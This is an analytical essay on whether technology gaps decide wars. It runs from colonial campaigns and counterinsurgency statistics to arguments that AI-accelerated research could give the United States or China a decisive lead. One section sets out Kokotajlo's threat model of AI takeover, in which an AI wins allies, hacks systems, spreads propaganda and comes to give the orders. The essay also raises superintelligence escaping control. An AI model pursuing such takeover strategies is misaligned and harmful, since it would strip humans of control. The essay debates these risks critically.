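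The campaign was also ruining the Company financially. In August Cecil Rhodes went into the hills almost unarmed to negotiate, and by October the two sides had made peace. The Ndebele leaders got an amnesty, and some became salaried chiefs under the Company. The Ndebele had won terms that the Company refused them in 1893, though they did not recover their independence.

The Company's position worsened in June 1896, when the Shona, who had supplied more than half the men in its columns at Shangani, started their own rising. Some southern Shona groups stayed out or helped the Company. The others fought from fortified hilltops and caves, which soldiers dynamited, and held out until late 1897. The loss of these allies is good evidence for MacDonald's view that local help is valuable, and for Adria Lawrence's objection that conquerors can destroy the ties they depend on.

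The weapons view explains the war of 1893 better than that of 1896. The Company had more machine guns in the second war and faced mostly the same people, so a change in the technology gap can't explain why that war was harder. The obvious explanations are the Ndebele's tactics and the terrain. But the absence of the police also gave the rising a much better start, and hunger later pushed the Ndebele toward peace. It is therefore uncertain how the same tactics would have worked against a full garrison, or how long a well-fed army could have stayed in the hills. Manco Inca's rising in Peru had ended in a similar way, with the defenders safe in difficult country and the invaders holding the towns.

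### The Boer War, 1899–1902

In October 1899 Britain went to war with the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, two small republics of Dutch-speaking settlers known as Boers. By then the Transvaal had used its gold revenue to buy tens of thousands of German Mauser magazine rifles. Carlson notes that the Boers also had current Maxim machine guns, automatic cannon known as pom-poms, and the latest artillery from Krupp and Creusot. It was the first colonial war in which the British faced modern weapons. The Boers also dug well-hidden trenches, knew the country and moved quickly on horseback.

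At Colenso in December 1899, fifteen months after Omdurman, a British army of about 20,000 tried to cross a river in front of Boer trenches. It had about 900 men killed and wounded, more than 20 times the Boers' loss of about 40. The Boers had no great advantage in equipment, but they were in trenches with magazine rifles and smokeless powder while the British walked toward them in the open. Jean de Bloch, a Polish banker whose work Carlson discusses, had just argued that such weapons would turn wars between modern armies into long, ruinous sieges.

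Britain responded by sending many more men, and by June 1900 its army had captured both Boer capitals, Bloemfontein and Pretoria. The Boer commanders had met in March, after Bloemfontein fell, to decide whether to surrender. According to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), they were closely divided, and they decided on guerrilla war because they trusted the British to show restraint toward the families and farms they would leave behind.

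That trust was misplaced. Kitchener, who took command late in 1900, burned farms and divided the country with barbed wire and thousands of small forts. His army moved Boer civilians into concentration camps, where Arreguín-Toft reports that as many as 28,000 women and children died. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. The last 20,000 or so Boer fighters surrendered in May 1902.

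The war cost Britain more than £200 million, over 80 times Churchill's incomplete figure for the reconquest of Sudan. Britain used roughly 450,000 soldiers against an enemy that never had more than about a fifth as many. If the Boers had carried spears and muskets, the war would presumably have been much shorter. Closing the technology gap therefore made conquest far more expensive, but it did not save the republics, because Britain was rich enough to pay and no other great power helped them.

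Local people also helped the British win. More than 5,000 Boers eventually fought for them, and thousands of Black Africans served as scouts and armed guards. However, most of these Boers changed sides only after their governments had lost the capitals, so it is hard to tell whether their defection helped cause the defeat or resulted from it.

Britain won the war and kept the territory, but its lasting control is harder to judge because the defeated Boers soon governed there. The peace terms promised them eventual self-government and postponed the question of votes for Black Africans until after it was granted. The Transvaal had an elected government again by 1907, and in 1910 Louis Botha, who had commanded the Boers at Colenso, became the first prime minister of a united South Africa within the British Empire.

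### Why strong states began to lose

Political scientists have tried to find out whether strong states have become worse at winning such wars. Two datasets suggest that they have.

| Dataset | Wars included | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyall and Wilson, great powers | Guerrilla wars, 1800–2005 | 81% before the First World War | 40% after it |
| Lyall and Wilson, other states | Guerrilla wars, 1800–2005 | 80% before the First World War | 33% after it |
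| Arreguín-Toft | Wars between very unequal sides, 1800–1999 | 88% in 1800–1849 | 49% in 1950–1999 |

*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, at least 100 casualties on each side, and rebels who avoided direct battle and tried to win over part of the population. The government won if it destroyed the rebel organization or ended the war without political concessions. A compromise was a draw, which the success rates count as a failure. By this standard an army can win nearly every engagement and still lose, as France did in Algeria. The nineteenth-century list is certainly incomplete, but the missing rebels are disproportionately likely to be ones that governments wiped out, so adding them would probably make the decline in government success steeper.

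Arreguín-Toft's sample is broader and includes conventional wars. He measures a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's result to allow for its commitments elsewhere. He includes a war if the stronger side still has at least five times its opponent's power. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of his later book, gives the stronger side's success rate as 88.2 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century, 79.5 percent in the second, 65.1 percent in the first half of the twentieth and 48.8 percent in the second. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which probably exaggerates the recent decline.

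His measure of power does not include weapons, so a large army with muskets could count as the strong side against a smaller one with machine guns. The figures therefore show that size has become a worse predictor of victory, but they do not directly show whether a technology gap has become one too.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the decline to strategy. A direct strategy targets the opposing army, while an indirect one targets the opponent's will to fight. The weak side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, such as attacks on civilians. Strong states won 76 percent of wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but only 37 percent of wars in which they used different kinds. When guerrillas refuse to meet a strong army in battle, the war drags on and the public in the strong state loses patience. In Vietnam, American forces often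 destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in pitched battles, and the North responded by putting more of its resources into the guerrilla war.

Differing approaches did become more common, rising from 5.9 percent of cases in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998. But this increase is too small to explain the decline. If strong states had kept winning 76 percent of one kind of war and 37 percent of the other, their overall success rate would have fallen only from about 74 to 67 percent:

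(0.941 × 76) + (0.059 × 37) ≈ 74

(0.778 × 76) + (0.222 × 37) ≈ 67

That is a fall of about 6 percentage points before rounding, but the actual fall was 39 points. Most of the decline must have come from something that made strong states lose more often even when the combination of strategies stayed the same.

When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft usually classified the war by its last phase, which could make strategy look more important than it was. The strategy in use when a war ends is more likely to be one that worked. For example, he counted the Boer War as a case of matching approaches because it ended with guerrillas facing concentration camps, although it began with two armies fighting battles.

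### The mechanization argument

Lyall and Wilson think that machines made armies worse at fighting guerrillas. They argue that until the First World War, most armies bought, requisitioned or stole much of their food from local people. Soldiers who did this every day learned the local languages, who held power and who disliked whom. This helped them tell rebels from bystanders, so although they were often brutal, they could better choose whom to reward or punish.

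A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts from home. More of its soldiers drive, repair and guard vehicles, so fewer can walk through villages. It lives on large bases and passes through places quickly. Local people have little reason to risk giving it information, since it will not be there to protect them the next day. Without that information, it arrests or kills the wrong people, and their relatives join the rebels.

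To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided each army's number of soldiers by its number of tanks and other armored vehicles in the year before the war. They sorted the armies into four groups by this ratio and compared their results after 1917. A government in the most mechanized group had about half the estimated chance of winning of one in the least mechanized group, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 7 to 89 percent. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other governments won 41 of 103.

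The helicopter result is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments are more likely to send helicopters to wars that are going badly. Trouble in the war may therefore have led to the use of helicopters, rather than the reverse. The vehicle count avoids this problem because it comes from before the war. The vehicle result also holds when wars are compared within the same decade, which makes it less likely that mechanization merely reflects some general change over time. But on its own the vehicle count improves the statistical model's fit by only about 2 percent, so other factors must explain most of how these wars turn out.

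Lyall and Wilson also found that between 1871 and 1917, armies with railways did somewhat worse against guerrillas than armies without them, though the evidence is borderline. They suggest that railways reduced soldiers' contact with local people and gave them long lines to guard. Yet a railway had brought Kitchener's army to Omdurman. If they are right, equipment that helps a state win battles can make the country harder to control afterward.

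Their results for terrain fit the Ndebele rising less well, because rebels in high country were no more successful than others. But they measured terrain by the average altitude of the war zone, which would not distinguish the caves of the Matobo Hills from the open plateau around them.

### MacDonald's reply

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that colonial governments lost in the twentieth century because colonial rule had become less profitable and less legitimate, not because the fighting itself had fundamentally changed. In the nineteenth century they had strong political will, little interference from other powers, plenty of local collaborators and the freedom to choose their wars. In the twentieth century they faced indifferent publics at home and hostile superpowers abroad, collaborators became scarce, and they had fewer options.

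The freedom to choose wars could greatly affect how often a government wins. A government that fights only the rebellions it expects to beat will have a high success rate however good its army is. If it later has to fight wherever a rebellion breaks out, the rate will fall even if its soldiers fight as well as before.

Some of Lyall and Wilson's results support MacDonald's argument. Being a foreign occupier made no measurable difference to a government's chances of winning before 1918, but it cut them by more than half afterward. Outside support for the rebels mattered at least as much as mechanization. Both results would be expected if nationalism and superpower rivalry had made foreign rule harder to maintain.

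MacDonald has more trouble explaining other results. States that were not great powers had almost the same decline, from 80 to 33 percent, and many of their later wars were against rebels at home. The declining legitimacy of colonies cannot directly explain those defeats, although superpower support for rebels might. His reliance on political will is also hard to reconcile with his argument in *Networks of Domination* that will depends partly on how a war is going. If publics lost interest because their armies were failing, something else must explain why the armies were failing.

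None of this research directly measures how the technology gap changed. Arreguín-Toft mentions the theory that the spread of modern small arms made conquest too expensive, but neither dataset compares the two sides' weapons. A guerrilla with an automatic rifle in 1960 was much closer to his opponent in firepower than a Mahdist with a spear had been, at least within a few hundred yards. But mechanization, nationalism, superpower aid and cheap automatic rifles all spread in the same decades. To separate their effects, researchers would need to record which weapons the rebels carried in each war.

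### Iraq after 2003

American and allied forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and reached central Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 American service members had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. By the withdrawal in December 2011 the total was about 4,500, so roughly 97 percent of the deaths came after Bush's announcement.

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The divisions belonged to the same army and fought in the same war, so the comparison avoids many of the differences that complicate the larger dataset.

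| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Daily patrols | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers who died | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th covers the whole 35,000-strong task force it belonged to, so the difference per soldier was even greater. In the area of the 101st, tips from local people rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week by January 2004. The division recorded about five attacks a day, while the average for American divisions in Iraq was about 25. The 4th had the highest known rate. The boundary between the two divisions split the town of Sharqat, and its mayor asked for the whole town to be placed under the 101st. But the 101st lost more than twice as many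 soldiers as the 4th, because men on foot were easier to kill.

Lyall and Wilson describe the comparison as suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the vehicles. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost power and jobs when the regime fell. The 101st had 70,000 Kurdish fighters in its area, from a population that had mostly welcomed the invasion. The commanders also made different choices. David Petraeus of the 101st set up formal arrangements with tribal leaders, while Raymond Odierno of the 4th favored shows of force. Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and the internal records came from the 101st, so the evidence is more detailed for that division.

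MacDonald, in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, puts more weight on the Americans' lack of local ties. They relied on exiles for information, disbanded the Iraqi army and barred former members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from government jobs. Violence fell after the Americans began paying Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province in September 2006. This is evidence that local allies help, but it counts against MacDonald's claim that useful ties have to be old. Many of these leaders had few ties to the Americans before the invasion, and some had recently been fighting them. The United States also sent about 30,000 more troops in 2007, so the alliances were not the only change.

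Iraq was also deeply divided, which in MacDonald's theory should have helped the invader. He replies that the divisions did limit the spread of the insurgency at first, but that the United States wanted a unified democracy, while colonial Britain could rule a divided country through whichever leaders would cooperate. Liberman agrees that divisions help a conqueror and hinder a nation-builder, but doubts that better treatment of the Sunnis would have solved the problem, because Shia leaders could have waited for the Americans to leave and then restricted Sunni power. Civil war returned in 2014, less than three years after the American withdrawal.

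## The argument that AI could open such a gap between great powers

European armies needed decades of invention to build the lead they had at Omdurman. Some writers on AI think one great power could gain a comparable lead over another within a few years, or even months. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole possessor of superintelligence to the conquistadors, and describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation".

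They distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure or a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, for instance by finding its opponents' submarines or shooting down their missiles. Only a strategic monopoly would be a fully decisive military advantage, because a state facing subnuclear dominance could still destroy its enemy's cities.

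Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to change what makes a country rich. Large numbers of AI agents could do the work of a skilled labor force, so a country with more AI chips would in effect have more workers. The leading country would then gain state capacity as well as military power. They do not conclude that either country should race for sole possession, because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

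In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves quickly enough, because AI might go from about as capable as people to far more capable in that time. His comparison with the Gulf War is of limited help, because the coalition had far more money and industry than Iraq as well as better technology, and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. Neither the United States nor China is that much stronger than the other.

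### From AI research to weapons

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so AI improves faster.
2. The improved AI becomes superintelligent and turns to weapons research, along with the materials, software and manufacturing that weapons depend on.
3. Weapons then improve many times faster than before, and a rival a few months behind on the calendar falls years or decades behind in technology.
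4. The leader builds enough of the new weapons, and uses or threatens to use them, before the rival catches up.

Forecasters have taken the first three steps seriously for some time. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think technology is likely to advance by a century's worth in a decade if companies keep scaling up AI. The paper also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the respondents thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years.

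These are informed guesses about something that has never happened. Rendall and colleagues do not treat them as a reason to race, arguing that a race could end with a rival in the lead, a war, or an AI that nobody controls.

### How months become years

Suppose two countries are developing weapons along the same path, and one is L months behind the other. The leader's research speeds up to s times the old pace, and the follower's does the same L months later. The follower is then behind by L × s months of progress at the old pace.

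| Lead on the calendar | Twice the old pace | 10 times | 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 200 years |

Aschenbrenner attributes a technological lead of 20 to 30 years to the Gulf War coalition. For a six-month lead to become that large, research would have to run at 40 to 60 times the old pace. At twice the old pace, a country would need a lead of 10 to 15 calendar years.

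The gap also takes time to open. When the leader has been working at the new pace for t months, and the follower is still working at the old one, the gap is:

L + (s − 1) × t

If the leader starts six months ahead and speeds up tenfold, the gap grows to 15 months of progress at the old pace after one month, 33 after three, and 60 after six. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stays at 60 months as long as both keep the same pace. Because the gap takes six months to reach its full size, a rival that knew what was happening would have a little time to react.

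If the pace of research keeps rising, a lead of the same number of months becomes more valuable. Suppose research runs at twice the old pace for half a year, then at 4 times, 8 times and 16 times for half a year each. A country that stayed six months ahead would lead by one year of progress at the old pace at the end of the first period, and by eight years at the end of the fourth. Advocates of the argument usually imagine something like this.

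The formula leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, and it counts designs rather than the weapons soldiers actually have. It also treats all years of progress as equal, although weapons have improved much faster in some periods than in others. British infantry muskets changed little in the 130 years after Blenheim, but in the two decades or so before 1888 the army went from muzzle-loaders to magazine rifles. A gap of 20 years could therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on what there was to invent.

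### How fast AI research is moving now

The most detailed measurement covers AI research at a single company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

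The public estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. That may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

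A doubling supports the argument only if AI is causing it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that improvement without help from AI. METR thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

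Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's statements have also shifted. In its public report in August, it put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

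The estimate is still higher than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising.

### Why a tenfold speed-up in labor only doubles progress

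In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

AI capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and on how well the software uses it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If software used to account for half of all progress, it now has to improve three times as fast, and if it used to account for two-thirds, 2.5 times:

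(2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 3

(2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5

This matches Cotra's figure of roughly 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better software depends on computing power to test ideas as well as on researchers' labor. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, and the speed of improvement rises with the square root of each. To improve software 2 to 3 times as fast, labor must therefore go 4 to 9 times as far. Because the easy improvements also run out sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

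| What has sped up at Anthropic | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Code merged per day | 8 times |
| Researchers' labor | About 10 times |
| Software improvements | 2 to 3 times |
| AI capabilities overall | About 2 times |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic and compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this figure implies coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output by that quarter, though others at METR disagree. Whichever estimate is right, using the speed-up in code or labor as s would greatly overstate how far ahead a lead puts a country.

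OpenAI's figures also show far more activity than progress. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organization. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and the company expected overall progress to lag behind such measures. OpenAI's November follow-up, with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, twice the share in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing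 complex code for running models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same November data against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Extrapolations from test scores implied that AI could do, with an 80 percent success rate, tasks 33 times as long as those it managed in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat test scores as a measure of real work. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which compares the pace of progress in two periods and could be right even if AI is less useful than its scores suggest. But METR's estimate also relies on tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

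At METR's central estimate, a six-month lead in AI equals about a year of progress at the old pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace puts it between 8 and 18 months. Kitchener's advantage over the Mahdists was far larger, so the argument depends on the pace continuing to rise. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

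### The missing measurement for weapons

All of these estimates are for AI research, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for weapons. Weapons research would probably speed up less, because AI researchers can test many ideas on a computer, while engineers have to build a new missile or submarine detector to test it. Rendall and colleagues note the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

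Cotra's model can be extended to show how much this matters. Let u be the increase in effective research labor, and let a be labor's share in producing results, with physical tests and equipment making up the rest. If AI increases only the labor, research speeds up by:

s = uᵃ

| Speed-up in research | Labor needed if a = 1/2 | Labor needed if a = 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
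| 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 6.25 million times |

The shares are only illustrative, but the table shows why advocates talk about superintelligence rather than very good research assistants. A labor increase of several thousand times is hard to imagine with human researchers, but less so with AI systems that can copy themselves and work around the clock. These systems could also learn more from each test, or replace some tests with simulations, which would raise labor's share. Some of the weapons Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, especially cyberweapons, are mostly software. The case for a large gap is therefore stronger for cyberattack than for submarines or missile defense, although a strategic monopoly would probably need a large gap in those two areas.

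### Kokotajlo's argument from allies

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the conquistadors as an example of overwhelming superiority, but Daniel Kokotajlo thinks their superiority was modest and wants to know how they won anyway. In his 2020 essay, which is about a takeover by an AI rather than a state, he responds to the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need almost godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

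In a short talk from June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo instead describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A would-be ruler can defeat rivals one at a time, and each victory brings in allies for the next fight. Some rivals change sides without fighting. People also tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so early success makes further success easier. On this model, an AI could begin with a small advantage and rely on allies for most of its strength.

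Kokotajlo's examples of such an advantage are fairly ordinary. They include better software for flying drones, aiming missile defenses, breaking into computers, analyzing intelligence and spreading propaganda. In the talk he adds a rifle that fires only when its camera shows that the bullet will hit. He suggests that one group of people, advised by AI, could defeat another, so the war might not look like people against robots. By the end, the AI advisers might be giving the orders.

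Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' diplomatic skill partly to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing and fortifying ports in Africa for generations, while the Incas had never dealt with invaders like these. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but he thinks greater intelligence might make up for that.

Some of the history supports his argument less than he suggests. He denies that the conquistadors failed many times for each success, but Matthew Restall finds that more Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded. He also says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed that year. And he plays down the people and ships that Spain and Portugal kept sending. An AI acting alone would have no such reinforcements unless it could create them by copying itself onto enough computers.

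### The objection about disease

Matthew Barnett and other readers of the essay objected that epidemics accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. If so, the conquests are poor evidence that a small advantage is enough to defeat a healthy society. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had since read three very long histories and that his original claims were correct.

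His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded with about a thousand men at a time and no help from an epidemic. But Albuquerque was capturing harbors, not an empire. I think the caveat is right for Mexico, where the Spaniards probably needed the smallpox epidemic as well as their allies and weapons.

In the discussion after the talk, one participant compared conquest to an epidemic. Once an invader's advantage passes some threshold, how far the conquest spreads depends more on the number of people available to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Another asked why, then, no empire has ever covered the world. The replies were that large empires have trouble communicating and staying united, and that premodern ones rarely grew much beyond 60 million people before breaking up. AI might ease the communication problem, since copies of one system could presumably administer distant places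 in the same way, but it is unclear whether the copies would stay loyal to one another.

Another objection was that conquest did not really build on itself in Mexico. Local states were already enemies and looking for allies when the Spaniards arrived, so Cortés may have found his support more than he created it. This fits what happened in Tlaxcala. It implies that a small advantage is much more dangerous where people are already divided than where they are united.

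### How far the point applies to states

If Kokotajlo is right, a state might not need a decades-long lead to defeat a rival. A country with somewhat better AI could offer it to other governments in return for bases, minerals or diplomatic support, and those unsure who would win might join the likely winner early. A lead too small to defeat China or the United States directly could still leave either one short of allies. This seems to me a more plausible use of a short lead than a sudden war, but it would be slow, and the other side could make its own offers.

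Winning allies inside the rival country would be much harder. A Chinese province or an American state could not simply change sides and bring an army with it, as the subject cities of the Aztec Empire could. The difference in experience would also be smaller, because the United States and China have studied each other for decades.

A state that relied on AI to win might also end up like Tlaxcala, which was on the winning side but depended on an ally it could not control. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might gain power over both the winning and the losing country.

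## The argument that peer states would not face such a gap, and what would settle it

Great powers are much harder to defeat than the kingdoms Europeans conquered. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist who studies war, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AI would not change this. He does not predict when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He accepts that an army with AGI would make better and faster decisions, but thinks both advantages have limits against a capable opponent.

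Better decisions help less than one might expect because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British commanders had noticed the deception sooner, they could have cut off the army advancing through the Ardennes. An AI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble. A new military AI might also have blind spots that an opponent could exploit.

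Well-prepared defenses are another limit. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. AI could find the route through such a defense with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even those losses to be heavy.

Speed has limits too, because opponents look for ways to stop each new weapon. In Ukraine, both armies countered drones with radio jamming and simple nets. Opponents also destroy machines quickly, so an army that relies on them can fight only as fast as its factories replace the machines it loses. Even a complete victory would not make people obey. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda could make this harder, since people may resist more if they suspect a message came from an enemy's AI.

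Finally, nuclear weapons protect a great power's most important interests. Weisiger reasons that they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that the damage from a single hit could outweigh the gains from any victory.

Most of this is convincing if the lead is small. Ukraine and Russia can counter each other's drones because they have similar technology, whereas the Mahdists could not make anything to stop a shrapnel shell. Weisiger himself expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and those that fail to adopt it. His argument therefore depends on the weaker great power staying fairly close behind.

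### What a decisive military advantage would require

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues from history, comparing AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which many industries use in many ways. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) summarizes Ding and Dafoe's view: a country is unlikely to turn progress in AI quickly into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and AI may not speed up their manufacture much until robots improve.

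Gradual change can still produce a very large gap if only one side changes. Britain industrialized over more than a century and ended up far ahead of Sudan. But France and Germany industrialized too, so none of the three could treat the others as it treated African kingdoms. The history of general-purpose technologies is therefore reassuring only for a country that adopts AI about as fast as the leader.

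Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage:

- Military power would have to rise very suddenly. If it rose gradually, other countries could build their own systems and keep up.
- Rivals would have to fail to stop the project. If they could see early on where it was heading, they could threaten or attack it.
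- The new capabilities would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can be first without being far ahead. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

These conditions, together with the colonial wars, suggest five questions on which the disagreement turns.

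| Question | In the colonial wars | Between the United States and China in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the weaker side get the technology? | Usually only in small amounts or old models | Yes, both countries develop advanced AI |
| Can the stronger side field enough weapons in time? | Yes, it had decades | Uncertain, since major weapons take years to build |
| Can the weaker side strike the stronger side's homeland? | No | Yes, with nuclear weapons |
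| Is the weaker side divided? | Often | Not into armed states that could change sides |
| What does the stronger side want? | Usually to rule | More likely to coerce, or to win a limited war |

### Whether the weaker side can get the technology

China develops its own AI models, whereas Menelik and the Boers had to buy their modern rifles from Europe. By most accounts, the Chinese models are close to the American ones. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put them 6 percent behind in performance in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in reporting a small gap.

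Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns, however, that China's models may fall up to nine months behind because of US export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

These figures are hard to compare. A developer could take a few weeks or more than a year to close a 3 percent difference on a test, and the nine-month figure is a warning about the future rather than a measurement. Outside tests also miss models that companies keep private. But even if research moves at twice its old pace, a nine-month lag equals only about a year and a half of progress at the old pace, less than a tenth of the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991.

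China also does not depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one Chinese developer failed, others could presumably take its place.

A country that falls behind could also catch up almost at once by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity, on which the top level can keep out the best-funded state hackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

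However, a stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run it, much as the Mahdists' captured rifles were of limited use with poor ammunition. Nobody yet knows whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power for AI would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, raises this question and suggests tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency.

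Those who expect a decisive gap can reply that even a small lead may grow into a large one once AI does most AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but note that each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

The best evidence would be regular measurements of the lag in months, using the same tests for both countries and including unreleased models. A lag of the same length matters more as research speeds up, so Chinese developers would have to keep shortening it to stop the gap from growing.

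### Whether the stronger side can field enough weapons in time

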